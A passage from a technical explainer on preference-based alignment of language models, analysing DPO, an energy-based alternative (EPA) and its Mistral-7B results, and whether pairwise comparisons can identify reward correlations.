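These results match the theory, but the setting is very simple, with at most three possible answers. SPO also had an advantage because it used the share of voters who preferred each colour directly from the dataset, while RLHF had to learn a reward model first. The experiment therefore supports the claim that SPO can find a maximal lottery once the pair probabilities are known, but it doesn't test how well SPO works when a network has to estimate those probabilities for responses that annotators have never compared.

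## What does an energy-based preference model add to the Bradley–Terry model?

The Bradley–Terry model describes a choice between two responses. In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose an energy-based model of choosing the best response among all possible ones. They argue that because DPO relies on Bradley–Terry, it can produce the wrong language model even with unlimited comparisons, and that their model always has a single best fit.

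Hong and colleagues published the paper in the 2025 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The published abstract repeats both claims and still reports better benchmark results than DPO. It omits the preprint abstract's claim that the error of their training method almost surely vanishes with enough negative examples.

### Why the best policy is a Boltzmann distribution

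RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The derivation of DPO relied on the optimum being $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the normaliser. To prove this, solve for $r(y)$ and substitute it into the objective, which gives

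$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. It is the distribution of an energy-based model (a Boltzmann distribution, in physics) with energy $-r(y)/\beta - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$.

In the example, the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, the reference model is uniform, and $\beta = 1$. A policy that always writes A has a reward of 1 and a penalty of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, so $J = -0.10$. The reference model has $J = 0.33$. The Boltzmann distribution, which writes A with probability 0.576, has $J = \log Z = 0.45$.

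Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ shows that the log-ratio reward, $h(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, equals the true reward $r(y)$ plus a constant when $\pi = \pi^*$. Conversely, if $h(y) = r(y) + C$ for every response, then $\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}e^{C/\beta}$. These probabilities must add up to one, so $C = -\beta\log Z$ and $\pi = \pi^*$. Hong and colleagues, who credit these steps to earlier work, call the condition "slope-1 linearity" because a plot of $h$ against $r$ is a straight line with slope 1. The condition must hold for every response, including those that annotators never saw.

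Reaching $\pi^*$ is worthwhile only if $\pi^*$ is a good target. Yun, Kim and colleagues argue in *Alignment as Distribution Learning* that the standard RLHF objective encourages degenerate, deterministic policies. A small $\beta$ does push $\pi^*$ toward determinism. With $\beta = 0.01$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$.

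### A response that nobody samples

Suppose annotators compare A with B but never see C. In the example above, the DPO loss is smallest when $h(A) - h(B) = 1$, which requires the policy to write A $e$ times as often as B. For any $q$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, the following policy does that:

$$\pi(A) = 0.731\,(1-q), \qquad \pi(B) = 0.269\,(1-q), \qquad \pi(C) = q.$$

The RLHF optimum is the policy with $q = 0.212$, but a policy that writes C 99% of the time has exactly the same DPO loss.

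Hong and colleagues prove the general case in the same way. They start with a policy that minimises the DPO loss and a response $y^*$ that no comparison includes. They multiply the probability of every other response by some $c$ between 0 and 1, and give the freed probability to $y^*$. This changes the log-ratio reward of every other response by $\beta\log c$, so the differences between those rewards stay the same. The new policy therefore has the same loss as the original, and adding more comparisons without $y^*$ would not distinguish the two.

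More generally, if the comparison graph for a prompt has $k$ disconnected parts, each part has its own unknown constant. Probabilities must add up to one, which fixes only one of these constants, so DPO leaves the other $k - 1$ free.

The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to move probability in this way. A real language model shares parameters between responses and starts from the reference model, so its training favours some minimisers over others. Hong and colleagues give some evidence that training doesn't find the right one. They looked at the log-ratio rewards that a DPO-trained model gives to texts written in response to other prompts. These texts don't answer the prompt, so their rewards should be far lower than those of the rejected responses, but they were not substantially lower. The practical harm is less clear, because the reference model already gives such texts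 a tiny probability and an error in their reward may never affect what the model writes.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* describes a more visible failure. DPO's log-ratio rewards tend towards infinite magnitude, and sometimes the probabilities of even the preferred responses go to zero. Both can happen when a pair has only one label. Suppose the only data is that A beat B, and the policy starts with a probability of one third for each of A, B and C. If it moves to 0.01 for A, 0.000001 for B and the rest for C, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.0001, although A has become much less likely. The paper proposes training a separate reward model and making the language model's log-ratio rewards match that model's rewards.

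### The Infinite Preference Model

Hong and colleagues define $p(y)$ as the probability that annotators prefer $y$ to every other possible response. Their *Infinite Preference Model* sets

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}},$$

where the sum runs over every text the model could write. This is the Luce model applied to the set of all responses, with an energy of minus the reward.

The definition refers to a single choice from the whole set. If annotators instead compared A with B and A with C separately and independently, A would win both comparisons with probability $0.731^2 \approx 0.534$, whereas the Luce formula gives 0.576. The two probabilities differ because separate comparisons can form a cycle, in which no response beats all the others.

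The distribution $p$ over which response people would call the best also differs from the policy $\pi$, which describes what the language model writes. At the RLHF optimum, $\pi^*(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}$, so $\pi^*$ equals $p$ only in special cases such as the example above, where the reference model is uniform and $\beta = 1$.

The uniqueness theorem makes two assumptions:

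- Only finitely many responses have any chance of being the favourite.
- The reward is less than $+\infty$ for those responses and tends to $-\infty$ for all others.

Together, these assumptions keep the normaliser finite. Hong and colleagues call them mild and say that many other sets of assumptions would also work.

Now use the log-ratio reward $h$ as the score, and let $q$ be the model's distribution of favourites:

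$$q(y) = \frac{e^{h(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{h(y')}}.$$

The theorem states that the maximum-likelihood fit exists, is unique, and is reached if and only if $h$ equals the true reward plus a constant. For the proof, write the average loss over the true distribution of favourites as

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) + D(p\,\|\,q).$$

The divergence is zero only if $q = p$. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives $h(y) = r(y) + C$, where $C$ is the difference between the two log-normalisers. The policy is therefore $\pi^*$, by the earlier argument.

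The assumptions cause two difficulties. If all but finitely many responses have a reward of $-\infty$, then $\pi^*$ gives those responses zero probability. An ordinary language model gives every token a positive probability, so it can approach this policy but not reach it. The normaliser can also be infinite for other policies. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so $h(y) = 0$ for every text and the normaliser is a sum of infinitely many 1s. Limiting the length of responses would remove the second difficulty by making the set of texts finite.

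### From the model to a training loss

Even with a length limit, the normaliser has far too many terms to compute. Hong and colleagues avoid it with *energy discrepancy*, a method from Schröder and colleagues (2023). Take a favourite $y$, produce a noisy clue $z$ from it with probability $p(z\mid y)$, and ask the model which response the clue came from. Its answer is

$$q(y\mid z) = \frac{p(z\mid y)\,e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(z\mid y')\,e^{r(y')}}.$$

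The full normaliser cancels, leaving a sum over only the responses that could have produced the clue. Energy discrepancy is the average of $-\log q(y\mid z)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on the scores.

Energy discrepancy has the right model as its unique minimiser only if the clues link all the responses together, as the comparison graph must for pairs. The preprint states a weaker condition, that the clue leaves some uncertainty about the response, which isn't enough. Suppose A and B always produce one clue, and C and D always produce another. Each clue leaves two candidates, but adding 10 to the scores of both A and B doesn't change any of the model's predictions, so the minimiser isn't unique.

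To estimate the energy discrepancy, a developer replaces the sum with a sample of $M$ *negatives*, responses that the favourite should outscore. Dropping a constant $\log M$, the loss for a favourite $y$ with negatives $y_1, \dots, y_M$ is

$$-\log\frac{e^{h(y)}}{e^{h(y)} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{h(y_j)}}.$$

A second theorem states that the estimation error approaches zero as the numbers of favourites and negatives grow, if the clues and negatives satisfy a symmetry condition on the steps from response to clue and back.

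*Energy Preference Alignment* (EPA) is this loss with ordinary preference data. The chosen response $y_w$ serves as the favourite. The rejected responses are *strong negatives*, which resemble the favourite closely enough to be informative. Responses to other prompts in the same training batch are *weak negatives*, which add variety at no labelling cost. The model scores them as if they were answers to the current prompt. With one rejected response $y_l$ and a set $\mathcal{W}$ of weak negatives, the loss is

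$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EPA}} = -\log\frac{e^{h(y_w)}}{e^{h(y_w)} + e^{h(y_l)} + \sum_{y\in\mathcal{W}} e^{h(y)}}.$$

Without weak negatives, this is the DPO loss. For example, if the chosen response has a score of 1 and the rejected one a score of 0, the DPO loss is 0.313. Adding two weak negatives with scores of −3 raises the loss only to 0.340, but adding two with scores of 0 raises it to 0.744. Each negative's weight in the gradient is its share of the denominator. That share is about 1.3% for each weak negative in the first case and 17.5% in the second, so weak negatives have little effect unless the model scores them too highly. Hong and colleagues describe them as a form of regularisation added to DPO.

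The process that generates EPA's negatives doesn't satisfy the symmetry condition, so the theorem about vanishing error doesn't apply to EPA. Hong and colleagues note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and present EPA as a practical approximation. They also argue that the chosen response can be treated as the favourite because only finitely many responses could be better. That number could still be enormous, so the argument puts no useful limit on the error.

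### Other energy-based targets

Earlier RLHF methods also used energy-based models, but for other distributions. Hong and colleagues compare EPA with NCA and InfoNCA, two losses by Chen and colleagues (2024) whose energy-based model describes the optimal policy $\pi^*$ instead of people's favourites. NCA builds on noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model to tell samples of the target distribution apart from samples of a known noise distribution. Hong and colleagues treat InfoNCA as EPA without the weak negatives.

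In distributional policy gradients, developers write down the energy-based target in advance and train the policy to minimise its divergence from that target. If the target is $\pi^*$, the best policy is the same as in ordinary RLHF. But the developers must already know the reward, so the method doesn't address what comparisons can identify. In EPA, by contrast, the model learns the energy from the data.

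### Results on Mistral-7B

Hong and colleagues tested the losses on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been trained on demonstrations. They trained it further on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, labeled by GPT-4. In one version they used all four responses, and in the other they used only pairs in which the chosen response was the best of the four. For each method, they trained for three epochs (passes through the data) and kept the checkpoint with the highest score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. They also ran AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-turbo wrote the reference answers to the 805 prompts and also served as the judge.

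The baselines included IPO, which pushes the difference in log-ratio rewards towards a constant, and KTO, which models desirable and undesirable responses separately. DPO-PL applies the Luce model to a ranking by repeatedly choosing the best remaining response.

| Training data | Loss | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 8.16 | 5.47 | 6.44 |
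| Pairs | DPO | 17.43 | 15.24 | 7.55 |
| Pairs | IPO | 12.97 | 10.13 | 7.31 |
| Pairs | KTO | 12.62 | 11.29 | 7.21 |
| Pairs | NCA | 14.64 | 11.27 | 7.39 |
| Pairs | EPA | 19.20 | 19.26 | 7.71 |
| Four responses | DPO-PL | 15.95 | 14.68 | 7.57 |
| Four responses | NCA | 15.08 | 11.85 | 7.28 |
| Four responses | InfoNCA | 17.30 | 16.25 | 7.50 |
| Four responses | EPA | 22.03 | 21.44 | 7.58 |

EPA scores highest on every measure, although it leads by only 0.01 on MT-Bench with four responses. On pairs, its length-controlled win rate is 1.8 points above DPO's. A win rate of around 18% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points if each prompt counts as a win or a loss, so this gap alone is weak evidence. The 4-point gap in the raw win rate is stronger evidence, but it may partly reflect longer answers. GPT-4 models labelled the training data and judged both benchmarks, so the results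 measure how well each method satisfies GPT-4, and human annotators might disagree.

The next table varies the number of strong and weak negatives for each chosen response.

| Strong negatives | Weak negatives | Length-controlled win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (DPO) | 17.43 | 7.55 |
| 0 | 2 | 9.37 | 6.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 21.14 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.20 | 7.71 |
| 1 | 6 | 16.63 | 7.57 |
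| 3 | 0 (InfoNCA) | 17.30 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 22.03 | 7.58 |
| 3 | 8 | 24.54 | 7.19 |
| 3 | 10 | 23.58 | 7.43 |

Weak negatives alone barely improve on the starting model, but they usually help when combined with strong ones. With one strong negative, however, six weak negatives do worse than one or two, and fall below DPO on AlpacaEval. If EPA's main weakness were a poor approximation of the normaliser, adding negatives should keep improving the results. The best setting also differs between the two benchmarks. Three strong and eight weak negatives give the highest AlpacaEval win rate overall, but the lowest MT-Bench score of any setting with a strong negative.

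Hong and colleagues also added a constant margin to the rejected response's score. A margin of 1.4 has roughly the same effect as counting that response four times, since $e^{1.4} \approx 4$. The margin raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 17.43% to 22.33% and EPA's from 19.20% to 23.00%, so EPA's lead shrank to 0.67 points. It helped DPO more than weak negatives did, but it moves the scores away from the straight line the theory requires. If annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.731, the best-fitting score gap is 1 without a margin and about 2.0 with a margin of 1.4. The benchmark scores therefore don't show that EPA's advantage comes from recovering the true reward more accurately.

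Two other experiments fit the explanation that weak negatives act as regularisation. When Hong and colleagues tested checkpoints during training, DPO's MT-Bench score fell rapidly after the first epoch, while EPA's peaked at the end of the second and then declined more slowly. When they varied $\beta$, EPA generally had higher GPT-4 scores than DPO among policies far from the reference model, but the two were indistinguishable among policies close to it. Weak negatives also improved DPO, though not to EPA's level. EPA's main drawback is that it needs more computation and memory.

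### Is Bradley–Terry any less unique?

The two uniqueness results assume different amounts of data. The theorem for the Infinite Preference Model assumes the full distribution of favourites over all responses, while the argument against DPO assumes that at least one response is missing from the data. If no response is missing, the Bradley–Terry solution is also unique.

This follows from the earlier result that scores are unique up to a constant in a connected comparison graph. If the Bradley–Terry model holds with finite rewards, and unlimited comparisons link all the responses that the reference model can write, then $h$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and the policy is $\pi^*$. The comparisons fix every score difference without a sum over all responses, although Hong and colleagues say their proof doesn't carry over to Bradley–Terry because the constants come from such a sum.

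Two other papers from 2025 also derive uniqueness from pairwise information. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, generalise the DPO loss by treating it as the estimation of a likelihood ratio, and point out that the target policy's ratios identify it without a normaliser. This follows from

$$\frac{1}{\pi^*(a)} = \sum_b \frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi^*(a)}.$$

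In the three-response example, the ratios for $a = A$ are 1, 0.368 and 0.368, which add up to 1.736, so $\pi^*(A) = 1/1.736 = 0.576$. Computing the sum requires a ratio for every response, so this argument also requires full coverage. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) assumes that the comparisons encode the change from the reference policy to a target policy, and proves that the log-ratio reward is then the only Bradley–Terry reward that learns the target. In its controlled experiments with energy-based models, training with the log-ratio reward converged to the target policy, while training with the other objectives did not. That result supports DPO's choice of score, but it doesn't remove the need to cover every response.

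A language model that samples from its complete distribution gives every text a positive probability, so if it writes both responses in each pair, unlimited data would include every pair. But developers often cut off unlikely tokens, and a real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Hong and colleagues cite a related result by Tang and colleagues (2024) that, with data from the reference model, a pairwise loss stops tracking the RLHF objective once the policy has moved far enough from that model. Hong and colleagues' concern about coverage is therefore justified, but it also applies to their own method.

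For a given prompt, the EPA loss depends only on differences between the log-ratio rewards of texts in the dataset. If a text is missing from the dataset, the construction that Hong and colleagues used against DPO also works against EPA. Multiplying the probability of every other text by $c$ and giving the remaining probability to the missing text doesn't change the EPA loss. Weak negatives, which are responses to other prompts, reduce the number of missing texts for each prompt, but almost all possible texts are still missing.

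The Infinite Preference Model has a different problem if developers fit it directly to a finite sample. Suppose ten annotators each choose a favourite from all possible responses, and six choose A and four choose B. The best fit gives every other response a score of $-\infty$. That may be reasonable if the annotators considered those responses and rejected them, but in practice they have seen only a few responses.

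### What the weak negatives assume

Weak negatives, which are responses to other prompts, add judgements that no annotator made. Hong and colleagues assume that such a response is almost impossible to prefer. This is usually true, but a request for clarification or a polite refusal can suit many prompts, and two prompts in a dataset may contain nearly the same question.

The effect is easiest to see with weak negatives alone. Let $p_w(y\mid x)$ be the probability that $y$ is the chosen response to prompt $x$, and let $m(y)$ be the probability of drawing $y$ as a weak negative. With unlimited data, the best-fitting score is

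$$h(x,y) = \log\frac{p_w(y\mid x)}{m(y)} + C(x).$$

As in the earlier example where a strong model wrote the winners and a weak one the losers, this score measures how much more often a text appears in one source than in the other. Here, it favours responses that are specific to the prompt. If two responses are equally likely to be the chosen one, but the first is ten times as common among responses to other prompts, the first scores $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ lower. The starting model already writes answers that fit the prompt, which may explain why training on weak negatives alone raised its win rate only from 8.16% to 9.37%.

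The information about quality has to come from strong negatives, because the chosen responses are not a fair sample of people's favourites. Suppose a language model writes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Annotators see pairs of independently written responses and choose according to Bradley–Terry scores of 1 for A and 0 for B and C. (If both responses are the same, that response counts as chosen.) A is chosen in 14% of records and B in 57%, although 58% of annotators would choose A if they saw all three. To correct for how often the model writes each response, the loss has to compare each chosen response with the one it beat. In EPA, the DPO loss makes this comparison.

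### Still one score per response

The Infinite Preference Model gives each response one score and obeys IIA, so it isn't richer than Bradley–Terry. It predicts the same pair probabilities, so it can't represent circular preferences either. When every pair of "dog", "cat" and "feline" splits evenly, it also wrongly predicts equal shares for the three. An energy-based model is richer only if the energy depends on more than one score per response. The energy could depend on the pair, as in the pair model described earlier, or on the possible reward values of each response, as in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*.

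The choice between the two models still matters when annotators violate IIA, because pairwise comparisons and choices of a favourite then lead to different rewards. In the two-type model of Xu and colleagues, 60% of annotators prefer type 1. If there are 100 possible responses of type 1 and 10 of type 2, pairwise comparisons give type 1 the higher score, by 0.41 as before. But if annotators could choose a favourite from all 110 responses, each type 1 response would get 0.6% of the choices and each type 2 response 4%, so the Infinite Preference Model would give type 2 the higher score, by $\log(4/0.6) \approx 1.90$.

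Most annotators prefer type 1. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model whose responses are 80% type 1, the scores from pairs raise that share to 86%, but the scores from favourites reduce it to 37.5%. Xu and colleagues found the same reversal with larger sets, but here the set contains every possible response. EPA was trained on pairs and sets of four, which can't show how people would choose from all responses, so the model has to rely on IIA to infer those choices.

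## Can pairwise comparisons identify the spread and correlation of rewards?

A model can drop IIA by giving each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single score. The spread of a response's rewards measures how much people differ about it. The correlation between two responses' rewards measures whether people who like one tend to like the other. For example, everyone who likes the response "cat" also likes "feline". Pairwise comparisons carry some information about both spread and correlation, but they can't determine either without further assumptions.

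### The Gaussian model

Suppose the rewards that a randomly chosen annotator gives to all the responses follow a joint normal distribution. Let $\mu_a$ be the mean reward of response $a$, and let $\tau_{ab}$ be the standard deviation of the difference between the rewards of $a$ and $b$. The annotator prefers $a$ when that difference is positive, so

$$p(a\succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\tau_{ab}}\right), \qquad \tau_{ab}^2 = \operatorname{Var}(a) + \operatorname{Var}(b) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(a,b),$$

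where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Economists call this the correlated probit model. Thurstone's model with independent noise of equal variance is the special case where $\tau_{ab}$ is the same for every pair.

A pair probability determines only the ratio $z_{ab} = (\mu_a - \mu_b)/\tau_{ab}$. If 69% of annotators prefer A to B, the ratio is 0.5, so the average gap could be 1 with a standard deviation of 2, or 4 with a standard deviation of 8. Since the unit of reward is arbitrary, this ambiguity matters only when several pairs must be measured in the same unit.

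The comparisons do determine the order of the means, because $a$ wins more than half the time exactly when $\mu_a > \mu_b$. In the college-admissions example, most users preferred the response with the lower average utility, which can't happen in the Gaussian model because a normal distribution is symmetric.

Pairwise data can also refute the Gaussian model. It doesn't allow majority preferences to run in a circle, since the means have an order. Standard deviations of differences also obey the triangle inequality, $\tau_{AC} \le \tau_{AB} + \tau_{BC}$. If annotators usually prefer A to B and B to C, then

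$$z_{AC} = \frac{z_{AB}\tau_{AB} + z_{BC}\tau_{BC}}{\tau_{AC}} \ge \frac{z_{AB}\tau_{AB} + z_{BC}\tau_{BC}}{\tau_{AB}+\tau_{BC}} \ge \min(z_{AB}, z_{BC}).$$

If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.7, then under any Gaussian model A beats C with probability at least 0.7. An observed probability of 0.6 would rule out every Gaussian model, whatever its correlations.

### Two populations with the same pair probabilities

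For $n$ responses, the model has $n-1$ differences between means and $n(n-1)/2$ standard deviations. One of these numbers only sets the unit, which leaves $n(n-1)/2 + n - 2$ unknowns. Pairwise comparisons provide $n(n-1)/2$ probabilities, which is $n-2$ fewer than the number of unknowns. With three responses, there are four unknowns and three probabilities.

The two populations below show the practical effect of this shortfall. The differences have an even spread in only one of them.

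| | Even spread | Uneven spread |
|---|---|---|
| Means of A, B and C | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Standard deviation of A − B | 2 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of B − C | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of A − C | 2 | 3 |
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 0.69, 0.69, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.84 |
| Best-of-three shares of A, B and C | 63.0%, 27.2%, 9.7% | 67.9%, 29.2%, 2.9% |

The ratios are 0.5, 0.5 and 1 in both populations, so no number of pairwise comparisons can distinguish them. To find A's share of a three-way choice, let $\rho_A$ be the correlation between A's lead over B and A's lead over C. A is the favourite when both leads are positive, which has probability

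$$P_A = \Phi(z_{AB})\,\Phi(z_{AC}) + \int_0^{\rho_A} \varphi_2(z_{AB}, z_{AC}; r)\,dr,$$

where $\varphi_2(\cdot,\cdot\,; r)$ is the density of two standard normal variables with correlation $r$. The first term is 0.582. The correlation is $(4+4-4)/(2\cdot2\cdot2) = 0.5$ with even spread, which adds 0.049, and $(16+9-4)/(2\cdot4\cdot3) = 0.875$ with uneven spread, which adds 0.097.

The difference is easiest to see in C's share, which is more than three times as large in the even population. About 100 three-way choices would be enough for that gap to exceed two standard errors.

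Many other populations fit the same pair probabilities. If A's average lead over B is $k$ times B's average lead over C, the three ratios fix the standard deviations, and the triangle inequality allows any $k$ between 1/3 and 3. Across this range, A's best-of-three share runs from 53% to 69%. Random utility models in general have the same limits, so assuming a normal distribution doesn't narrow the range for A.

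The unknown $k$ also matters when a decision depends on the size of the gaps. Suppose a developer must choose between a system that always gives response B and one that gives A or C with equal probability. The two systems have equal average rewards in the even population, but in the uneven one the second system is better, with an average reward of 1.5 compared with 1 for the first. The second system is worse if the mean rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0. These means fit the same comparisons if the standard deviations are 2 for A − B, 4 for B − C and 3 for A − C.

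### The impossibility theorem

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that this failure occurs for any Gaussian model of three or more responses. Infinitely many other Gaussian models give the same pair probabilities, even after fixing the unit and the overall level of reward. The proof assumes that no difference between responses has zero variance and, more generally, that the differences have no exact linear relation.

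Suppose first that all the means are different. Change them slightly, to $\mu'_a$, and set

$$\tau'_{ab} = \tau_{ab}\,\frac{\mu'_a - \mu'_b}{\mu_a - \mu_b}.$$

Every ratio, and therefore every pair probability, stays the same. If the change is small enough, the new standard deviations still belong to a valid normal distribution. Apart from shifting or rescaling them all together, the means can change in $n-2$ independent ways, which matches the shortfall. If two responses have equal means, their pair probability is 1/2 for any standard deviation of the difference, so that standard deviation can change on its own.

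Cherapanamjeri and colleagues conclude that correlations cannot be learned from pairwise comparisons. This is true when all the means are equal, because every pair then splits evenly and the comparisons contain no information about spread. When the means differ, pairwise comparisons of ten responses provide 45 of the 53 numbers needed, although the missing eight can affect all the standard deviations.

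### What best-of-three choices add

Once the pair probabilities are known, A's best-of-three share determines $\rho_A$. The share's derivative with respect to $\rho_A$ is $\varphi_2(z_{AB}, z_{AC}; \rho_A)$, which is always positive, so each share corresponds to exactly one correlation. The shares of B and C determine $\rho_B$ and $\rho_C$ in the same way.

These correlations have a geometric meaning. The formula for the variance of a difference,

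$$\tau_{BC}^2 = \tau_{AB}^2 + \tau_{AC}^2 - 2\rho_A\,\tau_{AB}\,\tau_{AC},$$

is the law of cosines. The three standard deviations are the sides of a triangle, and the correlations are the cosines of its angles. Angles determine a triangle's shape but not its size, and here the size is just the arbitrary unit. Multiplying each side by its ratio $z$ gives the differences between the means.

In the population with uneven spread, the correlations are 0.875, 0.6875 and −0.25, so the angles are about 29°, 47° and 104°. A triangle with these angles has sides in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, which is the correct ratio of the standard deviations. The proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues uses the same steps in different notation.

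With more than three responses, each triple yields a triangle with its own unit. Two triples that share a pair also share a side, so both triangles can be expressed in the same unit. The theorem therefore extends to any number of responses.

For three responses, best-of-three choices alone aren't enough, although the paper describes its data that way. The shares of A, B and C contain only two free numbers, and there are four unknowns. The proof uses the probabilities of complete rankings, which it gets by subtracting best-of-three shares from pair probabilities, as in the earlier argument about the limits on a three-way choice. It therefore also requires pairwise choices from the same population. Together, the two kinds of data contain five free numbers, which leaves one to test the assumption of normality. Best-of-three choices alone might be enough for larger collections of responses, because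 these contain many overlapping triples, but the theorem doesn't show this.

Even complete rankings don't determine the correlation between the rewards themselves, because adding the same random amount to all of one person's rewards changes none of their choices. For example, the even population could have independent rewards with a variance of 2 each, or rewards with a variance of 4 each and a correlation of 0.5. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues remove this ambiguity by making each person's rewards sum to zero, which makes the correlation in this example −0.5. A correlation of zero therefore has no special meaning, though the data can still show that A and B are more alike than A and C.

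### The estimator and how much data it needs

The estimator follows the proof. For each triple, it applies the inverse of $\Phi$ to convert the observed win rates into ratios, searches for the angle whose predicted probabilities best match the observed ones, and solves the triangle. It then combines on the order of $n^2$ triples, rather than using every triple, which would take on the order of $n^3$.

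Let $\gamma$ be a lower bound on the probability of every possible ranking within every triple. The estimator recovers all means and covariances to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from

$$N \ge C\,\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2\,\gamma^{24}}\,\log\frac{n}{\delta}\,\log^6\frac{n}{\gamma\varepsilon}$$

rankings of three responses, where $C$ is a constant. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that every pair must appear in on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rankings, so no estimator can improve on the factor $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

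The dependence on $\gamma$ makes the guarantee useless as a guide to sample size. In the population with uneven spread, only 1.3% of people rank the responses C, A, B, so $\gamma^{-24}$ is about $10^{45}$. The lower bound gives a more realistic idea of how many rankings are needed. For 100 responses, estimating every covariance to within 0.0125 with 95% probability takes at least 490,000 rankings in the worst case. Preference datasets contain few judgements per prompt, so a reward model would have to learn correlations that carry over between prompts, which the theorem doesn't cover.

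### Experiments on synthetic data, sushi and films

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested whether a model could use some of a person's preferences to predict others. They sampled six items, gave the model a person's ranking of four, and had it predict which of the other two the person preferred. The Luce model can't use the ranking, because its noise is independent across items.

The next table shows median accuracy on synthetic data drawn from Gaussian models.

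| Means | Covariances | Luce model | Gaussian, from pairs | Gaussian, from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Independent, equal variance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal | Plus or minus one | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Equal | Random | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Random | Independent, equal variance | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Random | Plus or minus one | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random | Random | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

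When the means are equal, the model trained on pairs does no better than chance. With random means, it recovers much of the benefit of modelling correlations, and in one case all of it. This fits the parameter count, since pairs leave only $n-2$ parameters undetermined if the means differ. When the rewards are independent, the model trained on pairs does worse than the Luce model. It learns correlations that don't exist, and its results can depend on its starting values.

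The results on real data are less impressive. The researchers used rankings of sushi and ratings of jokes and films, in 16 combinations of dataset and model inputs. Best-of-three training beat pairwise training in all 16, by one to five percentage points. But it only matched the Luce model's median accuracy in 14 and was one point worse in another. It beat the Luce model only on a sushi dataset in which everyone ranked every item, by 68% to 66%. The researchers acknowledge that differences in average popularity explain most of what these models could predict.

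The estimated correlations are plausible. In the Netflix data, the two *Kill Bill* films have a correlation of 0.57, and *Independence Day* and *Lost in Translation* have one of −0.45. Accounting for correlations also changed the recommended menu of two kinds of sushi. The Luce model's menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, the two with the highest average utility. The Gaussian model trained on best-of-three choices replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, opinions of which vary widely and which tends to appeal to people who don't like tuna. More people in the test set found their favourite on the Gaussian model's menu. Selecting two alternative AI answers to show a user is the same kind of problem, but none of the experiments used AI responses.

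### Restrictions that make pairs sufficient

Collecting three-way choices isn't the only solution. Developers can also restrict the model until it has no more unknowns than the pairs can determine.

| Assumption about the rewards | Unknowns, 3 responses | Unknowns, 10 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Any covariances | 4 | 53 |
| Independent, unequal variances | 4 | 18 |
| Equal standard deviation for every difference | 2 | 9 |
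| Pair probabilities available | 3 | 45 |

If every reward difference has the same standard deviation, pairwise comparisons determine the mean rewards up to a choice of unit and an added constant. Rewards with equal variances meet this condition if they are independent or equally correlated. The condition implies that $z_{AC} = z_{AB} + z_{BC}$ for every triple, which developers can check. But the population with uneven spread also passes this check, since $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, even though its reward differences have standard deviations of 4, 2 and 3. Passing therefore shows only that some model with equal standard deviations fits the data.

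With three responses, assuming independence does not identify the variances, because independent rewards with means 8, 3 and 0 and standard deviations 8, 6 and 0 also give ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The assumption does narrow A's best-of-three share to between 58% and 67%. Counting unknowns shows that identifying the variances requires at least four responses and testing independence requires at least five. With ten responses, independence imposes 27 conditions that the data could violate. But pairwise comparisons can't confirm independence, because if an independent model fits, the construction from the impossibility theorem produces correlated models that fit equally well.

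A more promising restriction uses known features of the responses. Suppose each person's reward is a weighted sum of at least two features, and the weights vary across people with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $S$. If two responses differ by $\delta$ in their features, the probability of preferring one to the other is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m^\top\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^\top S\,\delta}}\right).$$

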